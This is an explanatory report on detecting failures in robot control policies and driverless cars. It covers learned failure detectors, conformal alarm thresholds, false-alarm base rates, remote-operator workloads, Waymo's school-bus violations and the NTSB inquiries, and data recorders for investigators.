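The patterns in a neural network's values that precede a failure, such as a robot arm dropping a pot, are hard to specify by hand, so a learned detector finds them in recordings of earlier runs. At each moment, the detector computes a score and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. Some detectors use a policy's written reasoning, but most use its internal values, the spread of its possible actions, or video.

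*SAFE* (2025) reports that when a policy fails, its internal values tend to fall in the same region whatever the task. The paper's detector, also called SAFE, is a small network of one or two layers that turns the values from the policy's last layer into a single score. Each run used to train it needs only a label of "success" or "failure", not the time of the failure. The detector adds less than a millisecond to each step.

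The developers tested the detector on three vision-language-action models that control robot arms, and kept some tasks out of the training data. They compared detectors by the chance that a failed run scores higher than a successful one (ROC-AUC). On average in simulation, the detector's two versions reached 81 and 82% on familiar tasks, and 78 and 77% on new ones. A simpler method, which checks whether the internal values lie closer to stored failures or to stored successes, reached 81% and 74%. Methods based on the probability that a policy assigned to its chosen actions scored only 48 to 56% on familiar tasks, so a policy's apparent confidence was a much poorer warning sign than its internal values. On a real arm with 13 tasks, one version again beat every alternative, and the other roughly matched the best alternative.

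Failed runs can be dangerous or expensive to collect, so Römer and colleagues designed a detector that needs only successful ones. It combines two scores:

- *Unfamiliar images.* One network has fixed random weights, and a second learns to copy its output on images from successful runs. On an unfamiliar image the copy is poor, and the size of the error is the score.
- *Uncertain actions.* The policy generates many possible action sequences for the same image. If they fall into a few tight groups, such as "go left" and "go right", the score is low. If they scatter, it is high.

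The detector raises an alarm only when both scores are high over a short period. The reason is that robots often cope with unfamiliar scenes, and that actions can be briefly uncertain in a run that succeeds. The test covered three simulated tasks and two real ones, folding a rope and pushing a chair. The results depend heavily on how the two scores are combined and on the type of threshold:

| Alarm when | Type of threshold | Failures caught | Successes falsely flagged | Average time of alarm (share of time limit) |
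|---|---|---|---|---|
| both scores are high | separate limit for each moment | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| both scores are high | curve fitted to whole runs | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| both scores are high | one fixed limit | 59% | 13% | 45% |
| either score is high | one fixed limit | 93% | 57% | 20% |
| either score is high | separate limit for each moment | 100% | 95% | 2% |

The version in the last row flags nearly every run, which is why its detection appears perfect and almost immediate. A catch rate or warning time means little without the false alarm rate.

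Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, improved on the training of *SAFE*. If a robot grasps a carrot correctly and then drops it beside the bowl, a label of "failure" on the whole run teaches the detector that the good grasp was a failure too. Park and colleagues instead trained their detector so that the highest score in a failed run exceeds the highest score in a successful one, wherever in the run it occurs. A second training goal makes scores higher after the sharpest rise than before it. These are the balanced accuracies on ten long simulated tasks, some of which they kept out of the training data:

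| Detector | OpenVLA, familiar tasks | OpenVLA, new tasks | π0, familiar tasks | π0, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | 85% | 83% | 89% | 89% |
| *SAFE* (better version) | 82% | 78% | 87% | 80% |
| Uncertain actions only, from Römer and colleagues | 61% | 60% | 67% | 61% |

The policies OpenVLA and π0 controlled a real arm that moved cubes. *SAFE* did slightly better than Park and colleagues' detector on familiar tasks (99% against 97%) but worse on new ones (80% against 91%). Park and colleagues also asked a general-purpose model that interprets images whether each run was failing. Its balanced accuracy was 71%, against 84% for their detector, and each check took 2.3 seconds instead of a millisecond.

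A detector can also work without training. Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, made four copies of a policy, each with small random changes to its weights. When the original and the copies propose different actions for the same scene, the training data probably didn't cover that scene well. Across 6,000 simulated runs with moved objects, changed backgrounds or altered colours, the method's balanced accuracy was 76%, the best of the five methods compared. In the hardest set, where objects had moved, it was 61%.

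A real robot arm that had learned to pick up a green cup was tested on a black one. An adapted version of Römer and colleagues' unfamiliar-image score achieved 91%, compared with 83% for the method it was compared with. The test had a single task and one obvious change, so unfamiliar images probably coincided with failure more often.

### How early the alarm comes

An alarm raised after a robot has dropped a cup is a useful record, but it comes too late to prevent the damage. Liu and colleagues built a detector meant to warn before damage is visible. One part scores the current camera images. A second part takes those images and the actions the policy has just proposed, predicts what the first part would extract from the images after those actions, and scores the prediction. Either part can raise the alarm.

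To time the alarms, they asked a language model to mark when each failed run began to go wrong, so the times are approximate. These are the results for 75 failed runs of OpenVLA:

| Detector | Failures caught | Average time of alarm, compared with the start of the failure | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 61 | earlier by 8% of the run | 77% |
| Römer and colleagues | 51 | later by 49% of the run | 81% |
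| *SAFE*, simple version | 37 | later by 5% of the run | 69% |
| *SAFE*, version with memory | 12 | earlier by 10% of the run | 53% |

The detector with the highest balanced accuracy raised its alarms about half a run too late to prevent any failures. The version of *SAFE* with memory gave the earliest warnings, but only for the 12 failures it caught.

The simple version scored 82% in Park and colleagues' test and 69% in Liu and colleagues' test, which used the same policy and set of tasks. The training labels probably explain much of the gap, because Liu and colleagues retrained it with labels that rise gradually through a failed run. With plain labels, it scored 80% in their test but detected failures on average 92% of the way through a run, counting missed failures as 100%. The gradual labels moved average detection up to 64% but lowered accuracy by 11 points.

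A monitor must also keep up with the robot. In Liu and colleagues' timings, one step of the policy took 67 milliseconds, and scoring the current images took 10 milliseconds. Römer and colleagues' detector, which needs many action sequences for each decision, took 225 milliseconds, including the time to run the policy. An arm that waited for this check would make decisions less than a third as often as one that ran only the policy.

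Few of these tests let the alarm stop the robot. *SentryVLA* (Lyu, Chen and Beksi, 2026) is an exception. Its monitor measures how far a policy's internal state lies from the states in normal runs. Lyu and colleagues gave a real arm tasks at the edge of its reach. When the monitor could not pause the arm, the arm triggered its built-in safety stop in all 20 trials. When the monitor could pause it, the safety stop triggered in 4 of 20 trials, because the monitor halted the other 16 first. The researchers deliberately provoked this one type of failure, so the experiment shows that an early pause is possible, but not how often the monitor would catch failures in daily work.

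### New tasks

Average scores on new tasks hide large differences between groups of tasks. Lyu and colleagues tested π0 on four groups of simulated tasks, keeping some tasks in each group out of the training data. On these new tasks, the simple version of *SAFE* had an ROC-AUC of 93% in a group with different objects but 51% in a group where the objects' positions varied. Their own detector scored 97% and 58% in the same two groups. Chance is 50%, so neither detector did much better than guessing in the second group.

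Liu and colleagues trained detectors on seven of OpenVLA's ten tasks and tested them on the other three. Their own detector had a balanced accuracy of 68%, and the others had between 59% and 66%, even though the team had set the thresholds using successful runs of the three new tasks. A buyer who reads that a detector is 85% accurate should therefore ask which tasks that figure was measured on, and test the detector on the robot's actual work.

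### Setting the threshold

A score of 0.7 means nothing until someone decides whether it should trigger an alarm. Most of these detectors use conformal prediction, a statistical method that derives the threshold from past runs. Lee and Har use a simple form of it. They collect *N* successful runs, note the highest score in each, sort these scores from low to high, and take the *k*-th as the threshold:

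*k* = (*N* + 1) × (1 − target false alarm rate), rounded up

With 99 successful runs and a target of 5%, *k* is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the threshold is the 95th smallest score.

The reasoning doesn't depend on how the scores are distributed. A new successful run of the same kind brings the total to 100. If nothing sets it apart from the others, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 (lowest) to 100. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks 96 or higher, which has a 5 in 100 chance.

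A 5% target needs at least 19 calibration runs, and with exactly 19 the threshold is the highest score. With only 10 runs, *k* would be 11, and there is no eleventh score. The 5% is an average over many possible sets of calibration runs, so with one particular set of 99, the long-run false alarm rate will usually be between 2 and 10%.

The guarantee applies to the whole run because the method uses each run's highest score. Setting a separate 5% limit for each moment does not keep the false-alarm rate for the whole run to 5%. If a run had 20 independent moments, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Römer and colleagues' best-performing threshold was set separately for each moment, which helps explain why it flagged 35% of successful runs.

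Combining alarms so that any one of them can trigger the detector also raises the false-alarm rate. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, each of the detector's two parts had a target false-alarm rate of 15%. Out of 75 successful runs, one part falsely flagged 14 and the other 13, but the detector as a whole flagged 21, or 28%.

Conformal prediction guarantees nothing about missed failures. A detector that produced one random number per run would meet the 5% false-alarm target but catch only 5% of failures. Römer and colleagues point out that a similar guarantee for failures would require a collection of failed runs. Even then, the guarantee would cover only failures like those in the collection.

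The guarantee also no longer holds when the surroundings change. If all 99 calibration runs took place in daylight, the threshold may produce far more than 5% false alarms at dusk, or far fewer alarms of any kind. Römer and colleagues aimed for false alarm rates between 1 and 10%, but even the two types of threshold that the guarantee covers falsely flagged 13 and 16% of successful runs. Their test included successes with altered objects and starting positions, which the guarantee doesn't cover. They also used the same runs for training and calibration, which strictly speaking breaks the guarantee's conditions.

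In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tested a real robot arm among clutter, new objects and changed lighting. They measured F1, a score between 0 and 1 that is high only if a detector catches most failures and most of its alarms are real. When π0 controlled the arm, the *SAFE* detector scored 0.41, lower than the 0.73 it would have scored by declaring every run a failure.

That comparison is harsh because more than half of the runs failed, and F1 doesn't count successful runs that were correctly left unflagged. Still, the detector clearly missed many failures. Rajaprakash and colleagues then added runs with distracting objects and reworded instructions to the training and calibration data, which raised the score to 0.54. With another policy, π0-FAST, the same change raised the score from 0.75 to 0.81, just above the 0.77 for declaring every run a failure. They note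 that adding these runs does not restore the formal guarantee, and that the detector could still fail under changes unlike the added ones.

### When failures are rare

In most of these tests, between a fifth and a half of the runs failed. A commercial fleet would go out of business at such rates. Suppose instead that 1 mission in 1,000 fails, and that a detector catches 90% of failures and falsely flags 5% of successful missions. In 100,000 missions:

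| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission fails | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Mission succeeds | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,085 | 94,915 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms, or 1.8%, are real. The proportion is this low even though the detector isn't faulty, because there are 999 successful missions for every failure. False alarms on even a small share of the successful missions outnumber the failures the detector catches.

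The same arithmetic applies to published results. In Liu and colleagues' test with the 15% targets, half of the 150 runs failed. The detector caught 62 failures and falsely flagged 21 successes, so 75% of its alarms were real. In a fleet where 1 mission in 1,000 failed, about 0.3% of the same detector's alarms would be real, or one in 340.

Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms, but for half of all alarms to be real at a catch rate of 90%, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.09%. By the conformal formula, setting a threshold for that target takes at least 1,100 successful calibration runs. A threshold that high would also miss more failures. In Römer and colleagues' results, the change that cut false alarms from 35% to 16% also cut the catch rate from 91% to 72%.

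A second, independent check is often more effective. If another monitor with the same error rates examines only the 5,085 flagged missions, it confirms 81 of the 90 failures and about 250 of the false alarms, so roughly a quarter of the remaining alarms are real. However, the two monitors together miss 19 failures in 100 instead of 10. If both are wrong about the same missions, for instance because they use the same camera, the second check removes few false alarms.

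The right threshold also depends on what an alarm triggers. At 1.8%, there are about 56 alarms for every real failure caught. If a robot pauses for ten seconds at each alarm, the fleet loses a little over nine minutes per failure caught, which is worthwhile if a failure could injure someone. If each alarm sends a technician on a one-hour trip, technicians spend 56 hours per failure caught. A developer can therefore use a low threshold for slowing down and a higher one for calling a person. But some automatic responses are also risky, since a car that brakes hard on a false alarm can cause a crash.

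People who work with frequent false alarms also tend to respond more slowly or stop responding, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. A fleet that flies 1,000 missions a day would produce about 51 alarms, of which on average fewer than one would be real. An operator who dismissed every alarm without reading it would be right 98% of the time. If the operator acts on one alarm in three, chosen more or less at random, a detector that catches 90% of failures leads to action on only 30% of them.

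The absence of an alarm is also informative. In the table, a mission without an alarm has about a 1 in 9,500 chance of failing, compared with 1 in 1,000 for missions in general. But the 1 in 9,500 figure depends on the 90% catch rate, which developers can measure only on the kinds of failure they have collected. If the detector never flags a certain kind of failure, the absence of an alarm is no evidence that the failure isn't happening.

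## How remote operators use telemetry

When a car or drone has nobody on board, its alarms have to reach someone elsewhere who can act on them. The way the company arranges that person's job affects what they can notice.

In *continuous supervision*, a person watches one machine's live data constantly and can step in at any moment, as many drone pilots do. In *supervision by exception*, one person oversees several machines and looks closely at one only when it triggers an alarm or shows an odd value. In *remote assistance*, a person gives a driverless vehicle information or advice but doesn't drive it, and usually sees nothing from the vehicle until it requests help.

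The arrangement determines who or what has to detect a problem. A continuous supervisor has to notice it, while a supervisor by exception relies mostly on monitoring software. A remote assistant relies on the vehicle to request help, so remote assistance gives little protection when the vehicle makes an error it doesn't detect. The Uber car in Tempe would have had nothing to trigger a request, because its software predicted a clear path until 1.5 seconds before the impact.

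### What remote staff see, and how late

In February 2026 Edward Markey, a US senator, asked seven companies how they use remote staff. The published file of replies opens with the truck company Aurora's, Interiano (2026), *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*. The companies describe their arrangements as follows:

| Company | What remote staff can do | Stated delay on the link | Where they work |
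|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | give information or advice | not given | Texas, Pennsylvania |
| May Mobility | suggest driving choices or approve the vehicle's | 100 to 140 milliseconds | Michigan |
| Motional | approve the vehicle's plan or suggest another path | not given | Nevada |
| Nuro | give limited, structured input | "a few hundred milliseconds" in total | United States |
| Tesla | advise, change the path, and as a last resort drive at up to 10 mph | not given | Texas, California |
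| Waymo | answer questions, suggest paths | median 150 milliseconds one way in the US, 250 from abroad | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines |
| Zoox | assess the scene, suggest paths | not given | United States |

Only Tesla says its staff may drive a car remotely. Waymo has a tool that lets an agent prompt a stopped car to move out of a fast lane at 2 mph, but says it has used the tool only in training.

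Zoox's staff can see and hear what the car's sensors pick up, and can see the car's planned next action. Motional's staff receive outside camera and sensor views, a description of the situation and the car's proposed plan, but nothing from inside the cabin. The plan is part of the decision state, so staff at both companies can sometimes catch a bad decision as well as a bad detection.

Waymo's letter puts the average time between a request and an answer at "a matter of seconds", which includes both the link delay and the time the agent takes to look and respond. If the link takes 150 milliseconds each way and the agent takes five seconds, the scene the answer is based on is 5.3 seconds old by the time the answer arrives. A child walking at 1.4 metres a second covers more than 7 metres in that time, or about two traffic lanes.

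Waymo responds to this concern by saying that its software keeps driving and checking the advice against the current scene. The software can reject a suggested path if a cyclist has since moved into it. This check works for errors the software can detect by itself, but the car may have requested help because its software couldn't interpret the scene.

### How many vehicles one person can handle

Researchers who study how people control robots call this number the fan-out, and estimate it with a simple formula:

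vehicles per operator = time a vehicle runs unattended / time per intervention + 1

If a car runs for 20 minutes between requests and each request takes the operator 30 seconds, the fan-out (the number of cars one operator can handle) is 1,200 / 30 + 1 = 41. The operator helps one car while the other 40 drive themselves.

Waymo told Markey that it had more than 3,000 vehicles and about 70 agents on duty at any time, or roughly 43 vehicles per agent. If each request took 30 seconds, the formula implies that a car would have to run at least 42 × 30 = 1,260 seconds, or 21 minutes, between requests. This is a limit, not an estimate of how often cars send requests. Some vehicles are parked at any given moment, and Waymo keeps the real rate confidential.

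The formula assumes that vehicles ask for help one after another, with no gaps and no overlaps. Real requests bunch together. For a single operator, with requests at random times and answers of varying length, a standard result from queueing theory gives:

average wait = time per intervention × load / (1 − load)

Load is the share of an operator's time spent on requests. At 30 seconds per request, the average wait is 30 seconds at 50% load, two minutes at 80% and nine and a half minutes at 95%. An operator with 41 cars would be close to 100% load. Sharing a queue shortens waits considerably, and 70 operators sharing one at 80% load would answer almost every request immediately.

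But sharing helps only if the requests are unrelated. Suppose a power cut turns off a city's traffic lights, and each of 1,000 driverless cars needs a person's confirmation after every two minutes of driving. The fan-out drops from 41 to 120 / 30 + 1 = 5, so 70 agents can support 350 cars. They complete 140 requests a minute, so each car gets an answer about once every seven minutes. For every two minutes of driving, a car spends more than four and a half minutes waiting, possibly in the middle of a junction.

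School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* (2026) says that hundreds of Waymo cars stalled in junctions during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 and blocked emergency vehicles, and that the mayor asked for their removal. The article gives no source for the number. Waymo said at the time that its cars treat dead traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes request confirmation from a person, and that a surge of these requests had delayed the answers. The number of requests and their waiting times would show how much of the trouble came from the queue rather than from other causes, such as an overloaded mobile network.

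A company can plan for a surge by calling in more staff or taking cars off the road before the queue grows. Zoox says it tracks how busy its remote staff are and reduces the number of available robotaxis if necessary. It also helps if the vehicle has a safer fallback when nobody answers. Aurora requires its trucks to remain safe in that case, for example by pulling off the motorway. A car that stops in a junction may keep its passengers safe but block an ambulance behind it.

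### Attention and displays

Fan-out is calculated from the operator's time, but an operator with time to spare may still overlook a problem. In an experiment published in 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move round a dial in small steps and report its rare double steps. They detected about 85% of the double steps in the first half-hour and about 74% in the second, and did no better for the rest of the two-hour session.

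Someone who continuously supervises a reliable machine has to watch for rare events. Remote assistants don't, since each request shows them where to look, but they can still get tired. May Mobility gives its staff a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work, and Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts with breaks.

Andersson and Othman (2026), in *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, tested how a request for help and a second source of information affect an operator. Their 33 participants watched video simulations of a ground vehicle carrying supplies while a drone flew ahead to show the route. In one condition the vehicle prompted the participant to decide whether to take over, and in the other it decided itself. The drone's view either agreed with the vehicle's sensors or conflicted with them.

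Participants who received requests felt significantly more responsible for the mission, without a corresponding rise in mental workload. When the drone's view conflicted with the vehicle's sensors, participants were more likely to take manual control but did not take significantly longer to decide. The two conflicted half the time, yet participants still valued the drone's view and said it gave them a sense of safety. That feeling is not evidence that they made better decisions, and a view that leads people to take over more often helps only if the extra takeovers are justified.

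The two views in such a system sometimes conflict because they come from different times. A drone flying a minute ahead may show a clear track that a fallen tree has since blocked. Andersson and Othman therefore recommend that the display show the time difference between the two views. Their participants responded to short scenes, so the experiment doesn't measure how people perform after hours in which nothing happens.

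Showing operators a machine's reasons has had mixed results. In a simulation that Joseph Mercado, Jessie Chen and colleagues reported in 2016, operators chose between plans proposed by a software agent that was wrong in three missions out of eight. They performed better when the display explained more of the agent's reasoning, and their workload and response times did not increase.

In another 2016 experiment, Julia Wright, Chen and colleagues had participants guide a convoy with advice from a route planner that was right 66% of the time. Participants accepted bad advice less often when the planner gave reasons for it. When the planner explained its reasons in more detail, they performed worse and accepted bad advice more often again. The extra detail was true, but it took time to read and may have made the advice look better supported than it was.

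Operators may also lack a display that suits the job. *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems* (Cook and Smallman, 2013) draws on accounts of monitoring work from 27 experts on military and commercial unmanned vehicles. The displays of the time did not meet the needs of people supervising one vehicle, and Cook and Smallman doubted that they would suit people supervising several. They also warned that software for monitoring the automation gives operators another thing to monitor, a problem that frequent false alarms make worse.

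### Waymo and the school buses

All US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta approached the right side of a stopped bus from a side street. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then drove round the front of the bus near children getting off, and continued down its left side past the extended stop arm. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* includes Waymo's account that the bus was blocking a driveway the car was leaving, and that the bus's lights and stop sign were not visible. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October.

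Waymo later attributed a series of such events to its decision software. According to Waymo's explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars have features to keep them out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, the software could classify a car stopping for a school bus as being in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car could drive on to clear the path.

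This would have been hard to diagnose without data from the decision software. The detections could be correct, and the position and speed would show only that the car stopped for a bus and left too soon. A log entry such as "in the way of a priority vehicle" would have shown why the car left.

Waymo installed a fix on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. On 20 November the Austin school district sent a letter of complaint, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), listing 19 violations since the start of the school year. Five occurred after Waymo had assured the district on 5 November that new software was in place. In one of those five, a car drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road.

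The last of the 19 violations took place on 14 November, three days before Waymo finished installing the fix. The cars involved in those five may therefore still have had the old software, so the violations don't prove that the fix failed. Old software can't explain the later violations. Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses* (2025) quotes a complaint about a violation on 1 December. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026) lists four more, on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, which brought the total to 24.

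The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road for about four hours each morning and afternoon while buses were running. Waymo refused. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company believed its recent fixes were sufficient. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (2026) describes a four-hour test in early December with seven district buses and two Waymo cars. The district's transport director said two or three more violations followed.

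### "Is this a school bus with active signals?"

The violation on 12 January 2026 involved a remote agent. The main account, NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), is preliminary.

At about 7:55 in the morning, a bus was picking up students on East Oltorf Street in Austin, a road with two through lanes in each direction and a left-turn lane. It was daylight, the weather was clear and the road was dry. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo approached from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

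A Waymo sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus on the Waymo's side of the road. An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo drove past the bus with the stop arms still extended, and the car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus, five of them with human drivers, and nobody crashed.

In *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, Shepardson (2026) wrote that the other cars' passing prompted the Waymo's question. The NTSB gives the order of events but not the reason for the question.

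The agent could see from the prompt that the car had detected a possible school bus. But the prompt combined two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on. A "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus, that it was a bus with its signals off, or that the agent couldn't make out any signals. The log entry would be the same in all three cases.

The wording was also vague. School buses normally flash amber lights before they stop and red lights while children get on or off, and they also have turn signals and hazard lights. The prompt didn't mention the red lights or the stop arm, which are what matter legally. It also didn't mention children, or that the car would drive on if the answer was "No".

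The NTSB has not yet said what evidence the agent had. It has not established:

- whether the agent saw live video, a recording or a still image, and from which cameras
- whether the lights and stop arms were visible in it, and for how long the agent looked
- what the car's own software had detected, and how confident it was
- whether the agent could answer "can't tell"
- why the agent answered "No", and whether the car would have moved off without an answer

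A still image can capture a flashing light at a moment when it is off. The three cars in the lane beside the bus passed between it and the Waymo, so they may have briefly blocked the view. But if the images clearly showed a stop arm, the agent's training or attention would be a more likely explanation than the display.

Waymo's software can reject unsafe advice from a remote operator, but this safeguard works less well when the operator answers a question of fact. A car can check a suggested path against its lidar data. If its software could not interpret the signals reliably, it had no independent way to detect that the answer "No" was wrong.

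A wrong "No" is also much more dangerous than a wrong "Yes", because it can send the car past children crossing the road, while a wrong "Yes" only makes the car wait unnecessarily. Suppose that a car sends agents this question 1,000 times, that the bus is loading in 900 cases, and that agents are right 95% of the time. They would wrongly answer "No" in 45 of the 900 cases and rightly answer "No" in 95 of the other 100. Of the 140 "No" answers, 32% would be wrong.

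A company could therefore require a second "No", from an agent who hasn't seen the first reply, before the car moves off. With the same figures, about 2% of double "No" answers would be wrong if the agents' errors are independent.

### Who found the violations

Waymo's recall report says that its field monitoring identified an event on 22 September in which a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the stop arm had retracted. The Atlanta case has the same date, but it is unclear whether it was the same event. The report adds that Waymo only later determined that this was the first known event caused by the August software, and that engineers identified the cause in October while analysing a rise in such cases.

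Austin put cameras on all 519 of its school buses in 2024, and they recorded violations before Waymo's first known event. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* (2025) dates the 19 recorded violations to between 19 August, the first day of school, and 14 November. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* (2025) says they began in the first week of classes, about a month before Waymo's first known event and several weeks before Waymo had widely installed the August software release it blamed. Either some cars had that release early, or it was not the only cause.

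The bus cameras recorded the violations, but the pattern went unnoticed at first. Software on the buses selects possible offences, staff at the camera company filter them, and the school police make the final decision and send a citation to the vehicle's owner. Austin's assistant chief of school police said that bus drivers had not reported the Waymos, and that the police discovered the nature of the violations when they reviewed the video. The news from Atlanta prompted that review. NHTSA's investigation also began with a media report, not with data from Waymo.

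The bus cameras recorded the earliest known violations, and outside video brought the problem to the attention of the public and the regulator. Nobody outside Waymo can yet tell whether its engineers noticed the pattern in their own data or learned of it after citations started to arrive. The 12 citations that Waymo linked to the fault were for violations from 25 September onwards. In its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how it first learned of each incident. It also requested video of any remote assistance, the cars' planned paths, and their predictions of where other road users would go.

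*NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* (Koopman, 2026) argues that most reports come from Austin because its buses carry cameras, whereas in Atlanta someone has to witness the incident. A low number of reports from another city may therefore mean only that nobody is recording.

### Did the fix work?

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a formal query, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had solved the problem. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), NHTSA said that most of the incidents happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) adds that NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential. Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

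The fix did not end the violations, but knowing that most came afterwards isn't enough to tell whether it reduced them. If there were 20 violations in the ten weeks before the fix and 30 in the thirty weeks after it, 60% would have come afterwards even though the weekly rate had halved. A fair comparison would also account for how many cars were on the road and how many buses they met.

Waymo's figure has a similar weakness. A lack of citations is good evidence in Austin, where every bus has cameras, but much weaker in cities without them. The period since March also includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

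The same gap affects comparisons with human drivers. Waymo says it aims to do better than human drivers around school buses, while Koopman roughly estimates that it has done perhaps ten times worse. Austin's police pointed out that about 98% of drivers who received a citation in the first semester did not receive a second. But Waymo owns a fleet, so it is bound to receive more citations than someone with one car. A fair comparison needs the number of violations per encounter with a stopped bus. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo for the number of encounters, but no figure is public.

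The January case also suggests that a software fix may not be enough. The recall dealt with cars that moved off because their software classified them as being in the way. In January, a car stopped, sent a question to a person and received a wrong answer, which could happen even if the November fix worked perfectly. NHTSA has opened a query but has not yet determined what caused the later incidents or found that the fix failed. The NTSB, which opened its own investigation on 23 January according to Education Week (2026), has not determined a probable cause either.

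### What companies disclose about remote assistance

Markey asked the seven companies how often their vehicles call on remote staff and how often the answer changes what the vehicle does, and none gave a rate. Waymo called the figures trade secrets and said that the raw number of requests was not material because its cars resolve the vast majority of them before an agent answers. That is a good reason not to judge a car by its requests alone, but it doesn't apply to the number of answers that changed a car's behaviour or the share of those answers that were wrong.

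Motional published a breakdown of its remote interactions but not their total number. About 90% concerned unusual stationary obstacles in 2022, compared with about 6% by 2026. The drop suggests that the cars had become better at avoiding obstacles, but the share could also have fallen because other kinds of request increased. Without a total, the figures don't show whether the cars needed less help overall.

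About half of Waymo's remote assistance agents work in the Philippines. They must hold a local driving licence, and Waymo trains them in US road rules. A US-based team handles more complex work, such as responding to collisions. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo struck a nine-year-old girl in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) reports that an agent in Novi called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. Waymo says that an outside auditor, TÜV SÜD, reviewed its remote assistance in 2025 and found that it followed industry guidance.

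School Bus Fleet reports that Markey, in his own report on the replies, called for federal regulation and urged NHTSA to investigate further.

Markey had also asked about every crash, disengagement or near miss in which remote assistance played a part. Waymo declined on 17 February, again citing confidentiality. Two weeks later the NTSB published its account of the wrong answer in Austin. Because nobody crashed, the event may not have met Markey's definition and would not have appeared in public crash reports. It became known because the bus had cameras and a federal agency investigated.

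Even an investigator with full legal powers can examine only what a company has kept. Waymo, Tesla, Zoox and Motional say they log their remote interactions. May Mobility records its agents' screens and stores their proposals in the vehicle's log, but once a session ends, it doesn't keep the raw data that was streamed to them. If an agent gave a wrong answer, the screen recording might be the only evidence of what the agent saw.

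## Records kept for investigators

May Mobility decides which parts of a remote session to keep. Airlines have far less choice about their flight data, because aviation law lists the quantities an aircraft must record. The rules for cars are looser, and most robots are not subject to any recording rules.

### Four recorders

*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris et al., 2022) dates the first flight data recorders for large aircraft to 1958. Early models stored the pilots' control movements and the positions of the control surfaces. Modern ones record more than 1,000 quantities, including the heading, speed and altitude the pilots set on the autopilot.

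Engineers designed event data recorders for cars with human drivers, so these store pedal use and seat-belt status but nothing about what software detected.

A data storage system for automated driving, or DSSAD, mainly shows whether a person or the software was driving. UN Regulation 157, which covers cars that can keep their lane without supervision, requires a dated entry whenever the driving software switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, or starts an emergency manoeuvre.

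Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed the ethical black box for robots in 2017. A 2022 paper contains a draft standard for its use in robots that work among people.

| | Flight data recorder | Car event data recorder (US) | DSSAD (UN Regulation 157) | Ethical black box (2022 draft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period kept | latest 25 hours | 5 seconds before a crash (20 under the new rule), plus the crash | until newer events replace older ones | until the storage is full; no minimum |
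| Typical rate | 1 to 8 readings a second | 2 a second before the crash (10 under the new rule) | one entry per event | every 2 seconds; images every 10 |
| Location | yes | no | no | no field |
| Body state | yes | speed | no | optional |
| Sensor input | air pressure, temperature | no | no | optional |
| Detections | terrain and traffic warnings | no | no | no field |
| Decision state | autopilot modes and targets | no | on, off, takeover request, emergency manoeuvre | optional |
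| Control signals | yes | accelerator and brake | no | optional |

Suppose a car in automated mode hits a parked truck without braking. The event recorder shows the car's speed and that the brake was not applied, and the DSSAD shows that the software was driving. An investigator with both records would still not know whether the software had missed the truck or had detected it and not braked.

A recorder must also survive the accident. Flight recorders have housings that withstand fire and deep water. For cars, the UN working group on recorders had still not settled the question of fire-resistant storage in February 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2026).

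### Optional fields in the ethical black box

The draft standard lists 18 fields for the robot's operating data but requires only two, the time on the robot's own clock and a checksum. Each record also starts with its length, the date and the recorder's time. The optional fields include the commanded and actual position of each motor, the battery level, camera images, users' commands, and the robot's decision with the reason for it. A developer who logs decisions may still leave the reason blank.

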